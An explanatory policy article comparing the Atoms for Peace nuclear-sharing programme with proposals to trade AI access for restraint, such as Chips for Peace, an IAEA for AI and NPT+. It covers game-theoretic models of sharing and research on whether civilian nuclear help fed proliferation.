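# Atoms for Peace as a Model for Sharing AI: Where the Precedent Holds and Where It Fails

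## What Atoms for Peace offered and what it became

US President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, and the American programme of civilian nuclear assistance that followed took the same name. The United States gave or sold other countries research reactors, nuclear fuel, training and technical information, and those countries promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since proposed a similar access-for-restraint bargain, in which a state or company with advanced AI would share it with countries that accept limits on its use.

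"Atoms for Peace" refers to several arrangements. Eisenhower proposed an international pool of nuclear material, but it never came into being, and his government built a network of bilateral agreements instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with a much smaller role than its founders had planned. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made access to civilian nuclear technology a conditional right.

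### The nuclear goods

Reactors and bombs both need fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share. Most power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent, anything under 20 per cent counts as low enriched, and weapons designers generally want around 90 per cent. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make bomb material by enriching it further.

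Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238, the more common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel until it is separated chemically, a step called reprocessing. The plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, while the Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium. By about 1960 many countries were planning or building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* links the speed of that spread to the nuclear trade under Atoms for Peace.

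The programme's typical export was the research reactor, a small reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training, and generates little or no electricity. Some research reactors burn highly enriched uranium. Fischer notes in *History of the IAEA* that the American fuel for South Africa's SAFARI reactor was 90 per cent enriched. Others run on natural uranium and leave plutonium in their used fuel. The skills overlap too, since a chemist who learns to handle radioactive fuel in a civilian laboratory has learned part of what a weapons programme needs. An American government report of 1946 had already described the civilian and military development of atomic energy as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". This overlap is the reason for safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect any diversion of civilian material to weapons.

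### The pool Eisenhower proposed

Before 1953, American policy was largely to withhold nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred exchanges with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed, and the United States, Britain and Canada tried to corner the world's supply of uranium. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations to put every dangerous nuclear activity under the ownership or management of an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, as the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain did in 1952.

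In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) asked the "governments principally involved", including the Soviet Union, to contribute natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, then allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". He expected the first contributions to be small. He argued that the plan's great virtue was that governments could begin without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue over which Baruch's plan had failed.

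The bank was meant to work as a disarmament measure because material a government contributed could no longer go into a warhead. Over time, the two largest stockpiles would fall below the level at which either side could destroy the other in a surprise attack. The speech therefore placed restraints mainly on the suppliers, and Eisenhower did not spell out what a country drawing on the bank would have to promise in return. Fischer, in *Looking back*, treats safeguards on recipients as implicit in the speech and says they first appeared explicitly in the 1954 first draft of the agency's statute. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, summarises the initiative as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. That description fits the later programme and treaty better than it fits the speech.

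Eisenhower and his officials wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war and to put controls on a technology whose spread they could slow but not stop. They also wanted to win allies. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* describes their fear of a Soviet propaganda victory if Moscow offered civilian nuclear help first.

The pool failed mostly because the Soviet Union had little fissile material and did not want to give it up. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match other countries' contributions, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Even the American pledge involved less weapons-usable material than the figure suggests, since most of the uranium was generally expected to be low enriched. Fischer, who worked at the agency from its beginning, calls the pool a "technical fix" that could not replace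 a political decision to cut arsenals, and neither side had made that decision. The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

The bank would also have had few customers, because in 1957 competitively priced nuclear electricity was still years away and there was a glut of uranium. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had raised a more awkward objection, that the plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to his Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technical point better than the Secretary did. When the Soviets asked how Washington would prevent this spread, Smith and his colleagues could say only that "ways could be found".

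### The programme the United States built

In August 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act, allowing American companies and agencies to export nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. They usually did this under an agreement for cooperation between the United States and one other government. Turkey signed the first agreement under the new law in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries.

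Many members of Congress preferred this route to the pool because it let them choose who received American material and keep it from the Soviet Union and its allies. Recipients were "ordinarily" to send used fuel back to American plants for reprocessing, to keep accounts and admit inspectors, and eventually to accept the international agency's safeguards. The Soviet Union soon ran a rival programme, with agreements covering 26 countries by 1968. It asked recipients to pledge peaceful use and return used fuel, but did not ask for inspections.

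The agreements involved nuclear materials, money and promotion. By Nuclear Engineering International's count, the United States distributed more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under Atoms for Peace and related programmes, and the Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons. India received over $93 million in American loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, three-quarters of it for its first power reactor, at Tarapur. In February 1955 the United States sold India ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, for a Canadian-supplied research reactor still four years from completion. Later that year, at the New Delhi Trade Fair, nearly two million Indians visited an American exhibit with working models and a reactor diagram 30 feet high.

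Of everything Atoms for Peace shared, knowledge spread the furthest. The United States opened a school of nuclear science and engineering for foreign scientists at its Argonne Laboratory and declassified hundreds of studies and reports. At its suggestion, the United Nations held a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. About 1,500 delegates attended, with more than 1,000 scientific papers, and governments competed to release what they had kept secret. France published the method of reprocessing used fuel to recover plutonium. After the conference, the only nuclear technologies still secret were enrichment and the construction of the bomb itself. Nobody could withdraw the Geneva papers once they were published, whereas a fuel supplier can refuse to send further shipments.

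While preparing the agency's statute in 1956, American officials worried that promoting nuclear energy conflicted with controlling it, and some doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. John Hall, who ran the international division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the country should give up the policy and concluded that it should not. He reasoned that withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and would not prevent the spread of weapons, because suppliers who cared less about diversion would step in.

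### The agency and the treaty

Eight Western governments began negotiations on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined them in February 1956. The agency's Statute came into force on 29 July 1957, and its members first met in Vienna that October. The agency's two purposes are to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to seek to ensure that its assistance does not further any military purpose. The only legal obligation of membership was to pay a share of the budget. A government had to accept safeguards only if it received help from the agency.

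Control of the new body was itself valuable. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* argues that regulating a technology is always partly a claim to leadership in it, and the choice of the first Director General supports this. Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States secured the post for its candidate, Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman.

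Fischer lists four tasks Eisenhower intended for the agency: reducing weapons stockpiles, distributing nuclear material, safeguarding it, and acting as the world's clearing-house for nuclear information. When the agency opened, it was unlikely to do any of these soon. Suppliers sent material directly to customers, mostly under American safeguards, and the information had already been shared at the Geneva conference. The agency turned instead to technical assistance for developing countries and to medical and agricultural uses of radiation, which Fischer notes were hardly the reasons nations had created it.

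A late addition to the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency eventually gave the agency a larger role. Thailand, evidently prompted by the United States, proposed letting any state ask the agency to safeguard any of its own nuclear activities. The more cynical delegates thought no sane government would ask. The clause became a legal basis for inspections under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

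Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them. They also accept IAEA safeguards to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and suppliers undertake to export only where safeguards apply, as the Nautilus Institute's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997) sets out. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and consistently with its promises on weapons. It also commits the parties to help one another with equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing countries. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Nuclear Power Bargain* calls this a new bargain. Governments that had asked Washington for reactors as a favour under the 1954 Act could now point to a right, although Article IV names no particular technology that a supplier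 must hand over. Washington tightened its export law in 1978, which Fischer takes as the end of Atoms for Peace.

### The AI goods

A supplier of AI can offer several things. The most tangible are chips, the specialised processors that carry out an AI model's calculations, and the data centres that house them by the thousand. This equipment is usually called compute, a word that also means the amount of calculation it performs. Developers need a great deal of compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and more to run the model for users.

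Those internal numbers are the model weights, the finished product of training, and they are stored as a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model, adapt it to new purposes and remove protections its developer built in. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. This makes the weights available to all countries at once, including those that have made no promises.

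The alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the supplier's machines and users send it requests over the internet. The supplier can record the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. Compute can be hosted in the same way, when a customer rents time on chips in someone else's data centre. Hosted access can end quickly. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which offers selected organisations a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, to European bodies including the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that Europe was then shut out.

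The last of the goods is expertise, which includes both the people who know how to train, adapt and test models and the written methods they use. It has changed less since Argonne than the other goods have.

The two lists match only in part. An advanced chip is probably the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, since it is a hard-to-make physical object that a supplier can count, ship or withhold. Published weights are more like the Geneva papers than a shipment of fuel. Hosted access would be most like selling a neighbour electricity from a reactor in the supplier's own country, which Atoms for Peace did not offer. AI's civilian and military uses also overlap, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or break in. But Hatz points out that AI has no obvious equivalent to "weapons-grade", which for uranium is a percentage of uranium-235 at which a supplier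 could draw the line.

People still cite Atoms for Peace as a precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both held up the IAEA as a model for an international AI body, though the article argues against the idea. But the pool, the two-country agreements, the IAEA and the treaty right differ in who the supplier is, what the recipient promises and who checks that the promise is kept, so whether each could work for AI is a separate question.

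## Proposals to trade AI access for restraint

Writers who take Atoms for Peace as a model for AI copy different parts of it. Some adapt the NPT rule that suppliers export only where safeguards apply. They would let countries buy advanced chips only if those countries regulate AI. Others start with what poorer countries lack, as Eisenhower partly did. All discuss benefit-sharing (deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits), but they disagree about what a recipient should promise in return.

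### What could be shared and why

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what a supplier could share into resources, access and proceeds. Resources are the compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods that developers use to build AI. Access means use of a finished system through an app, a downloadable model or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use a hosted model. Proceeds are money, which could reach other countries as cash, shares in AI companies or grants from a global development fund.

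Suppliers and recipients would probably rank resources, access and money differently. Resources do the most to help a country build its own AI, which is also why a supplier would hesitate to part with them. *Options and Motivations* describes access as relatively easy to arrange, provided that someone guards against malicious use. Money gives recipients the most freedom, but it may leave them with no part in developing the technology.

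Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could help with compute by sending chips abroad, paying for cloud services, or joining several other states in a shared pool of compute and allotting time on it, much as states pool resources for particle physics at CERN. Of all the AI options, this pool is the closest to Eisenhower's bank.

The same paper identifies three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. Some people want faster economic growth in low- and middle-income countries and help for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Some want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs. The third motive is geopolitical, since governments with advanced AI could use access to win allies or cooperation on safety.

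Only the geopolitical motive calls for a promise in return, and that promise can undermine self-determination. A recipient that must use the supplier's cloud, or must not build competing models, may become more dependent. But some geopolitical aims do not require a bargain. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit harms everyone. The same reasoning could justify unconditionally sharing AI that detects disease outbreaks or defends computer networks.

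A supplier that wants a promise in exchange for AI access might ask for one of several. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which takes the viewpoint of the US government, describes two uses for strategic benefit-sharing: drawing states into a coalition for safe AI development, and protecting the American lead to allow more time for safety work. A country can join a safety coalition and still build an AI industry, but helping to protect another country's lead may require it to give up part of that ambition, and it would presumably ask for much more in exchange.

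### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the proposal closest in name to Eisenhower's. O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law and AI and a former OpenAI employee, proposes a package of three commitments. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core membership, and most other states could join if they accepted all three commitments.

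Members would begin by regulating frontier AI within their own borders. Developers would test a new model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it. If the tests found none that could contribute to a large-scale catastrophe, the agreement would leave the model to national law. If they found some, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. Governments would identify the developers to regulate by tracking who uses the most cloud compute, so the great majority of AI work would be unaffected.

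This commitment binds suppliers as well as recipients. Under the American programme of the 1950s, recipients accepted inspectors while the United States expanded its own arsenal. Under Chips for Peace, the heaviest duties would fall first on the United States, because the leading developers O'Keefe lists are all American companies. A country with no frontier developer would mainly be promising not to attract one by offering looser laws. That promise may restrict it little today, but could restrict it much more if its own industry grows.

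Under the benefit-sharing part of the proposal, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe suggests that each recipient could choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and institution-building, and cash. He wants recipients to lead in working out which of these would be worth having. He concedes that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's own benefit-sharing programmes fell short of their promises.

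In the interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe explained why he thinks the benefits are necessary. He said it seemed unrealistic, and in some sense immoral, for the United States to expect others to cooperate without an incentive. China was already offering aid with fewer conditions, he said, and he repeated a saying that a visit from China brings a hospital while a visit from the United States brings a lecture. A recipient will compare Chips for Peace with what it could obtain without accepting the supplier's conditions.

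The last commitment is to keep high-risk AI away from non-members. Members would coordinate export controls on chips, which O'Keefe treats as the counterpart of highly enriched uranium, and could extend them to large amounts of cloud compute and the weights of dangerous models. They would also require developers to protect those weights from theft. In its early years the arrangement might look much like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. The package depends on these controls, because a state that could buy the same chips elsewhere would have less reason to join or stay.

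O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefits could undo the agreement. A state might join, receive compute and model weights, and then break its commitments while keeping both. Benefits therefore have to be very useful to a member and of little use to one that defects. In the interview he proposed building data centres in recipient countries for inference, which means running already trained models. This proposal only partly meets the requirement. Such centres can be much smaller than those used for training, so a defector probably couldn't train a frontier model with one, but it would still keep the building and the chips.

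O'Keefe proposes detecting breaches through inspections by an international body, peer reviews among members, and the intelligence services of the most influential members. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. He thinks the scheme would work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. A government might well be more lenient with its own military AI project than with a company, and he offers no solution to that. He also accepts that the scheme would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry, unless the members then admitted China.

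### Agency, chip agreement and treaty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar trade, modelled on the nuclear regime. Like the IAEA, the International AI Agency would set safety standards, in this case for frontier AI, and monitor compliance with them, while also supporting research and access. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state until it has been found compliant with the agency's standards. Belfield takes this rule from Article III of the NPT.

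The Secure Chips Agreement would mainly give recipients permission to buy chips. O'Keefe would have rich members pay for benefits, whereas Belfield relies mostly on shutting non-compliant countries out of the market, though the agency would also provide some help with skills and computing infrastructure. Belfield expects that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent a new condition on purchases, but the agreement would give countries already under American export controls a way to have them loosened. Belfield nevertheless thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, partly because the allies fear espionage and China objects to the controls.

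Belfield proposes building up to the export rule in stages. Chip companies would first register who owns each advanced chip, which would require reports from as few as six firms. Auditors would then check these records, and manufacturers would add security features to the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage. The restriction would cover roughly one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

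Belfield responds to O'Keefe's problem of the defector by arguing that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company has to keep buying to stay competitive, so suppliers can punish a breach by refusing the next order and don't have to recover chips already delivered. This should work against a state that wants to stay at the frontier, but less well against one with more modest aims, because old chips keep running. Belfield also says the case for the whole approach would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of compute, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

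*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares ways to govern powerful technologies that armed forces want, and finds only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. Under this option, a form of non-proliferation the paper calls NPT+, states enforce limits on who may acquire the technology and agree on norms for its use. According to Hatz's summary, the plan also includes mechanisms for sharing benefits, which makes it an access-for-restraint bargain.

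NPT+ would require little of the states that are already ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers held back from developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that the great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out in smaller states. An agreement that spares the strongest states is easier to conclude, but it requires all the others to accept permanently lower status, which is an old complaint about the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that NPT+ would be enough on its own in some plausible circumstances. They consider two stricter arrangements, intrusive monitoring of all AI development and an international monopoly over the most advanced systems, and conclude that it is too early to tell which is most feasible.

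*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives more weight to recipients' needs. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe presents benefits largely as compensation for the burdens of regulation, whereas the framework starts from the danger that billions of people will miss out on AI's benefits and defines benefit-sharing as a fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". On that view, a country has a claim to the benefits, and safety limits the form in which it receives them. The difference resembles the one between the 1954 Act, under which Washington chose its customers, and the right in Article IV.

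A supplier that accepts such a claim has less to bargain with. One mechanism in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, which came out of a workshop, is an AI public infrastructure modelled on India's digital payments system. It would make datasets, models and APIs widely available. A supplier can hardly offer these as a reward if everyone already has them, though the infrastructure may be an excellent way to spread AI.

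### When a leader would share

None of these plans shows that the leading state would find sharing worthwhile. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines this question with a mathematical model of a technology race. Trager also co-wrote the NPT+ proposal with two others.

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident or other failure, which harms both states whichever caused it. At some unknown point, a further discovery brings "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In every later period, the state that got there first gains something and the other loses something.

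The leader may give the laggard some of its knowledge at the end of each period. Each ordinary discovery yields a total of α per period, which goes entirely to a state that holds it alone and is split equally if both states hold it. Giving away one discovery therefore reduces the leader's payoff by α/2 in every later period.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the distance between the two stays the same. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that for itself. If the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and the two race, a permanent punishment that game theorists call a grim trigger.

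Under this arrangement, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments, while the laggard uses methods that have already proved safe. But the laggard also accepts certain defeat and whatever losses follow. A government that fears domination by the winner may decide that no supply of older technology is worth accepting defeat.

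Whether the bargain holds depends heavily on α and on how far apart the two states are:

- If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race. It may do so without being offered anything, in which case the leader has no reason to share.
- If they are worth somewhat more, even a distant laggard would do research on its own account. The leader will then share with it only if the accidents that research could cause are costly enough.
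- In a middle range, the deal can work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close prefers to try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries.
- If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, both states want to keep racing and no gap allows a deal.

Stafford and Trager give a numerical example of the middle range. Research has a 40 per cent chance of success in each period, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. The expected damage from one state's research is 0.25 per period to each side, and α is 0.9. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. With these numbers, both states prefer the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would break it at one discovery behind, and the leader would break it at three or more. Such a deal could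 be available only briefly if the gap between the two was already changing before they reached it.

The model also suggests why a leader might do better to share technology than to pay cash. A laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. Regular payments fail because the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat makes the leader keep its word.

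This conflicts with O'Keefe's advice to offer benefits that a defector cannot use, so that recipients keep to the agreement. Stafford and Trager's laggard can use everything it has received, which gives the leader a reason to comply. A supplier that offers only hosted access protects itself well, but the recipient has no comparable way to hold it to the agreement. Dennis and colleagues note that if a country has planned around promised benefits and the supplier withdraws them, it could be worse off than before.

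The model also fits some recipients much better than others, because it explains a bargain between a leader and a rival that could plausibly catch up. Most countries that would receive help under Chips for Peace or the Oxford framework could not plausibly catch up, and neither could Turkey when it signed the first agreement under the 1954 Act. A leader might help them for many reasons, such as diplomatic support or safer use of AI, but not because it fears losing a race to them. Sharing with a country near the threshold could even backfire. Dennis and colleagues point out that it may narrow the gap and draw in a state that would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

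In the basic version, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager report that the bargain can hold without this, and suggest that a little cheating might help, since a laggard that can do some research in secret has more reason to sign. They think large-scale cheating would be visible in hiring and purchases. They don't settle how governments would measure a "discovery", but suggest that the leader might release all research completed before a certain date, or named advances on a schedule.

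### When a recipient would keep its promise

A recipient's side of the bargain comes down to a comparison between keeping the benefits and breaking the promise. The condition below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the proposals. It uses four quantities:

- V is the value to the recipient of continued access, beyond its outside option.
- p is the chance that the supplier detects a breach.
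- s is the share of V that the recipient keeps after expulsion.
- g is what the recipient gains from the breach itself.

A recipient that complies gets V. A recipient that breaches gets g for certain. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it also keeps all of V. With probability p the supplier finds out and expels it, and it keeps only sV. Breaching is therefore worth g + (1 − p)V + psV on average. Complying is at least as good when

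p(1 − s)V ≥ g

The left-hand side is the expected loss from a breach: the chance of being caught multiplied by what expulsion takes away.

Suppose V is 100 and p is 0.5. If the recipient keeps only a fifth of the benefit after expulsion (s = 0.2), the threat of expulsion deters any breach that would gain it up to 40. If it keeps nine-tenths (s = 0.9), the threat deters only breaches that would gain it up to 5. If it keeps everything (s = 1), the threat deters no breach that brings any gain.

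Better inspection can't make up for goods that a supplier is unable to withdraw. With s at 0.9, raising the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the largest deterred gain from 5 to 9, and even certain detection would lift it only to 10. To restore it to 40 with the chance of detection at 0.5, the supplier would have to offer benefits worth 800 instead of 100.

O'Keefe calls for benefits that help members and not defectors, which amounts to a high V and a low s. Hosted access has a low s because the supplier can close the account, while published weights have an s of about 1. Chips are somewhere between, and if Belfield is right about how fast they go out of date, their s falls the longer an expulsion lasts. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard keeps every discovery it has already received, so only future discoveries can serve as V.

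The condition assumes that a supplier always acts on a breach it detects. Suppliers with other interests at stake may not. If the supplier in the first example expelled only half of the violators it caught, the largest gain it could deter would fall from 40 to 20. The condition also assumes that a recipient who complies keeps its access. When suppliers cut off customers for unrelated reasons, as European organisations found with Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, compliance is worth less than V, which weakens the promise.

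### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics think any borrowing from nuclear history is a mistake, and Hatz collects the usual objections. Klyman and Piliero (2024), among others, argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that private organisations have a much larger role in developing AI than in developing nuclear weapons. Others add that software is hard to detect, that AI changes quickly and unpredictably, and that governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

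Proponents accept much of this. In the interview, O'Keefe said that uranium has really only two uses, weapons and civilian energy, whereas people have chips in their phones and games consoles. Limits on compute would therefore intrude on ordinary life in a way that limits on uranium do not. Belfield concedes that a finished model is intangible, but replies that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which a government can find and monitor. That is a fair answer before a model exists, but such monitoring no longer helps once somebody has released the weights. Hatz notes that even the main work on governing compute finds no direct nuclear parallel to that release.

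Hatz defends the comparison on the grounds that most authors do not need the two technologies to be closely alike. The review finds several uses that work despite the differences. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, can help describe more precisely how AI differs. Failures provide warnings. One study attributes the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to a suspicion that it would lock in American dominance, and infers that rivals will reject AI plans that do the same. The bold schemes of the 1940s also make it respectable to discuss equally bold ones now, such as the international monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider.

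This defence is persuasive as far as it goes, but the sample favours authors who already thought the comparison worth making, because Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Hatz also relays a problem that no choice of sample can fix. Nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can see what would have changed without Atoms for Peace.

Hatz separates these looser uses from the direct transfer of a policy, which does require close similarity. Belfield's export rule is a direct transfer, because it depends on advanced chips being scarce and necessary in roughly the way fissile material is. Stafford and Trager's argument depends much less on the comparison. They cite the NPT as an example, but their model applies to any race with a strong incentive to arrive first.

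## Whether nuclear sharing bought restraint

Governments signed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation in the second half of the twentieth century, enough for political scientists to compare the countries that received help with those that did not. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because they measured different outcomes. Some found that recipients were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, others found that they were not, and a third group found that offers of help persuaded governments to join the NPT.

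A government can join a treaty, forgo a weapons programme, or lack the ability to build a bomb, and none of these guarantees the others. Japan belongs to the NPT and has not actively pursued nuclear weapons, but it has extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, which leaves it much closer to a bomb than most countries. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not formally declare its reactors to the IAEA until 1992. Libya had a weapons programme but never produced a weapon.

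### Civilian help and weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) presents the best-known evidence against nuclear sharing, using data on bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to transfer nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The same was true of help that suppliers usually considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, the typical exports of Atoms for Peace. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

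Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), explains why help might have this effect. Civilian cooperation gives a country trained people and equipment, which make a bomb easier to build. It also creates a nuclear bureaucracy, whose officials and scientists may press their government to pursue weapons. This can happen even when suppliers judge a government's motives correctly, because it may import technology for civilian use in good faith and change its mind years later.

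The dissertation tests the argument with a Cox regression, which follows countries over time and estimates how much each of several factors raises or lowers the rate at which they start weapons programmes. The factors include civilian agreements and conditions that might make a government want a bomb. This method is better than counting which recipients ended up with weapons, because it compares countries that have not yet started a programme and accounts for when each one does.

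### Which way the cause runs

A government that wants a bomb has reason to ask for civilian help, so recipients could be more likely than other countries to start a weapons programme even if the help changed nothing. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 privately want a bomb. Sixteen of those 20 sign agreements for civilian help, as do 32 of the other 80. A quarter of the countries that want a bomb later start a weapons programme, with or without help, and no other country does. The 48 recipients then start four programmes, a rate of about 8 per cent, while the 52 other countries start one, a rate of about 2 per cent. Comparing these rates would suggest that help quadrupled the risk, although it had no effect.

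Real governments have sometimes behaved like the 16. In 1998 Iraq was under a United Nations embargo that still allowed it to import medical equipment. It bought several lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, and ordered 120 extra electronic switches as spare parts. These switches can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany authorised the sale of the machines, but the spare switches never arrived.

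Fuhrmann's own dissertation makes the problem look more serious. It finds that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civilian technology, and that states which had legally renounced the bomb were less likely to. This does not prove that the main result has cause and effect reversed, because aid that arrives after a weapons programme has begun cannot have caused it. But if suppliers did not avoid governments with open weapons programmes, they probably didn't avoid governments that were privately leaning towards one.

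Suppliers' motives cause a related difficulty. In a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann finds that suppliers mainly used nuclear aid to strengthen allies, befriend the enemies of their enemies, and support fellow democracies. He finds very little sign that they were trying to prevent proliferation. A country with a powerful enemy was therefore more likely to receive help and also had more reason to want a bomb. Researchers can adjust for the disputes and alliances they can measure, but not for a government's secret plans to build one.

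Fuhrmann adds short case studies of India and Pakistan, which can reveal motives that a dataset would miss. But both countries built bombs, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often civilian help did not lead to a bomb. The statistical result is best read as evidence that civilian help and weapons programmes went together more often than chance would explain. Some of that link is due to which countries asked for help, but how much is uncertain.

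### Sensitive and ordinary help

Some nuclear exports take a recipient much closer to a bomb than others. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) focuses on what he calls sensitive assistance. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Kroenig defines this as the transfer of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Everything else, including reactors, low-enriched fuel and the training of scientists, is ordinary civilian help. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection of research on the spread of nuclear weapons, present Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's studies as two accounts of how international cooperation can raise the risk of proliferation.

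The difference between them matters to a supplier deciding what to sell. If only sensitive assistance is dangerous, a supplier can offer training and reactors fairly safely as long as it withholds enrichment and reprocessing plants. If Fuhrmann is right, withholding those plants reduces the risk but leaves much of it. The question was still open in 2010, when *International Security*, which had published Fuhrmann's article, published a response by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (*Correspondence*, 2010).

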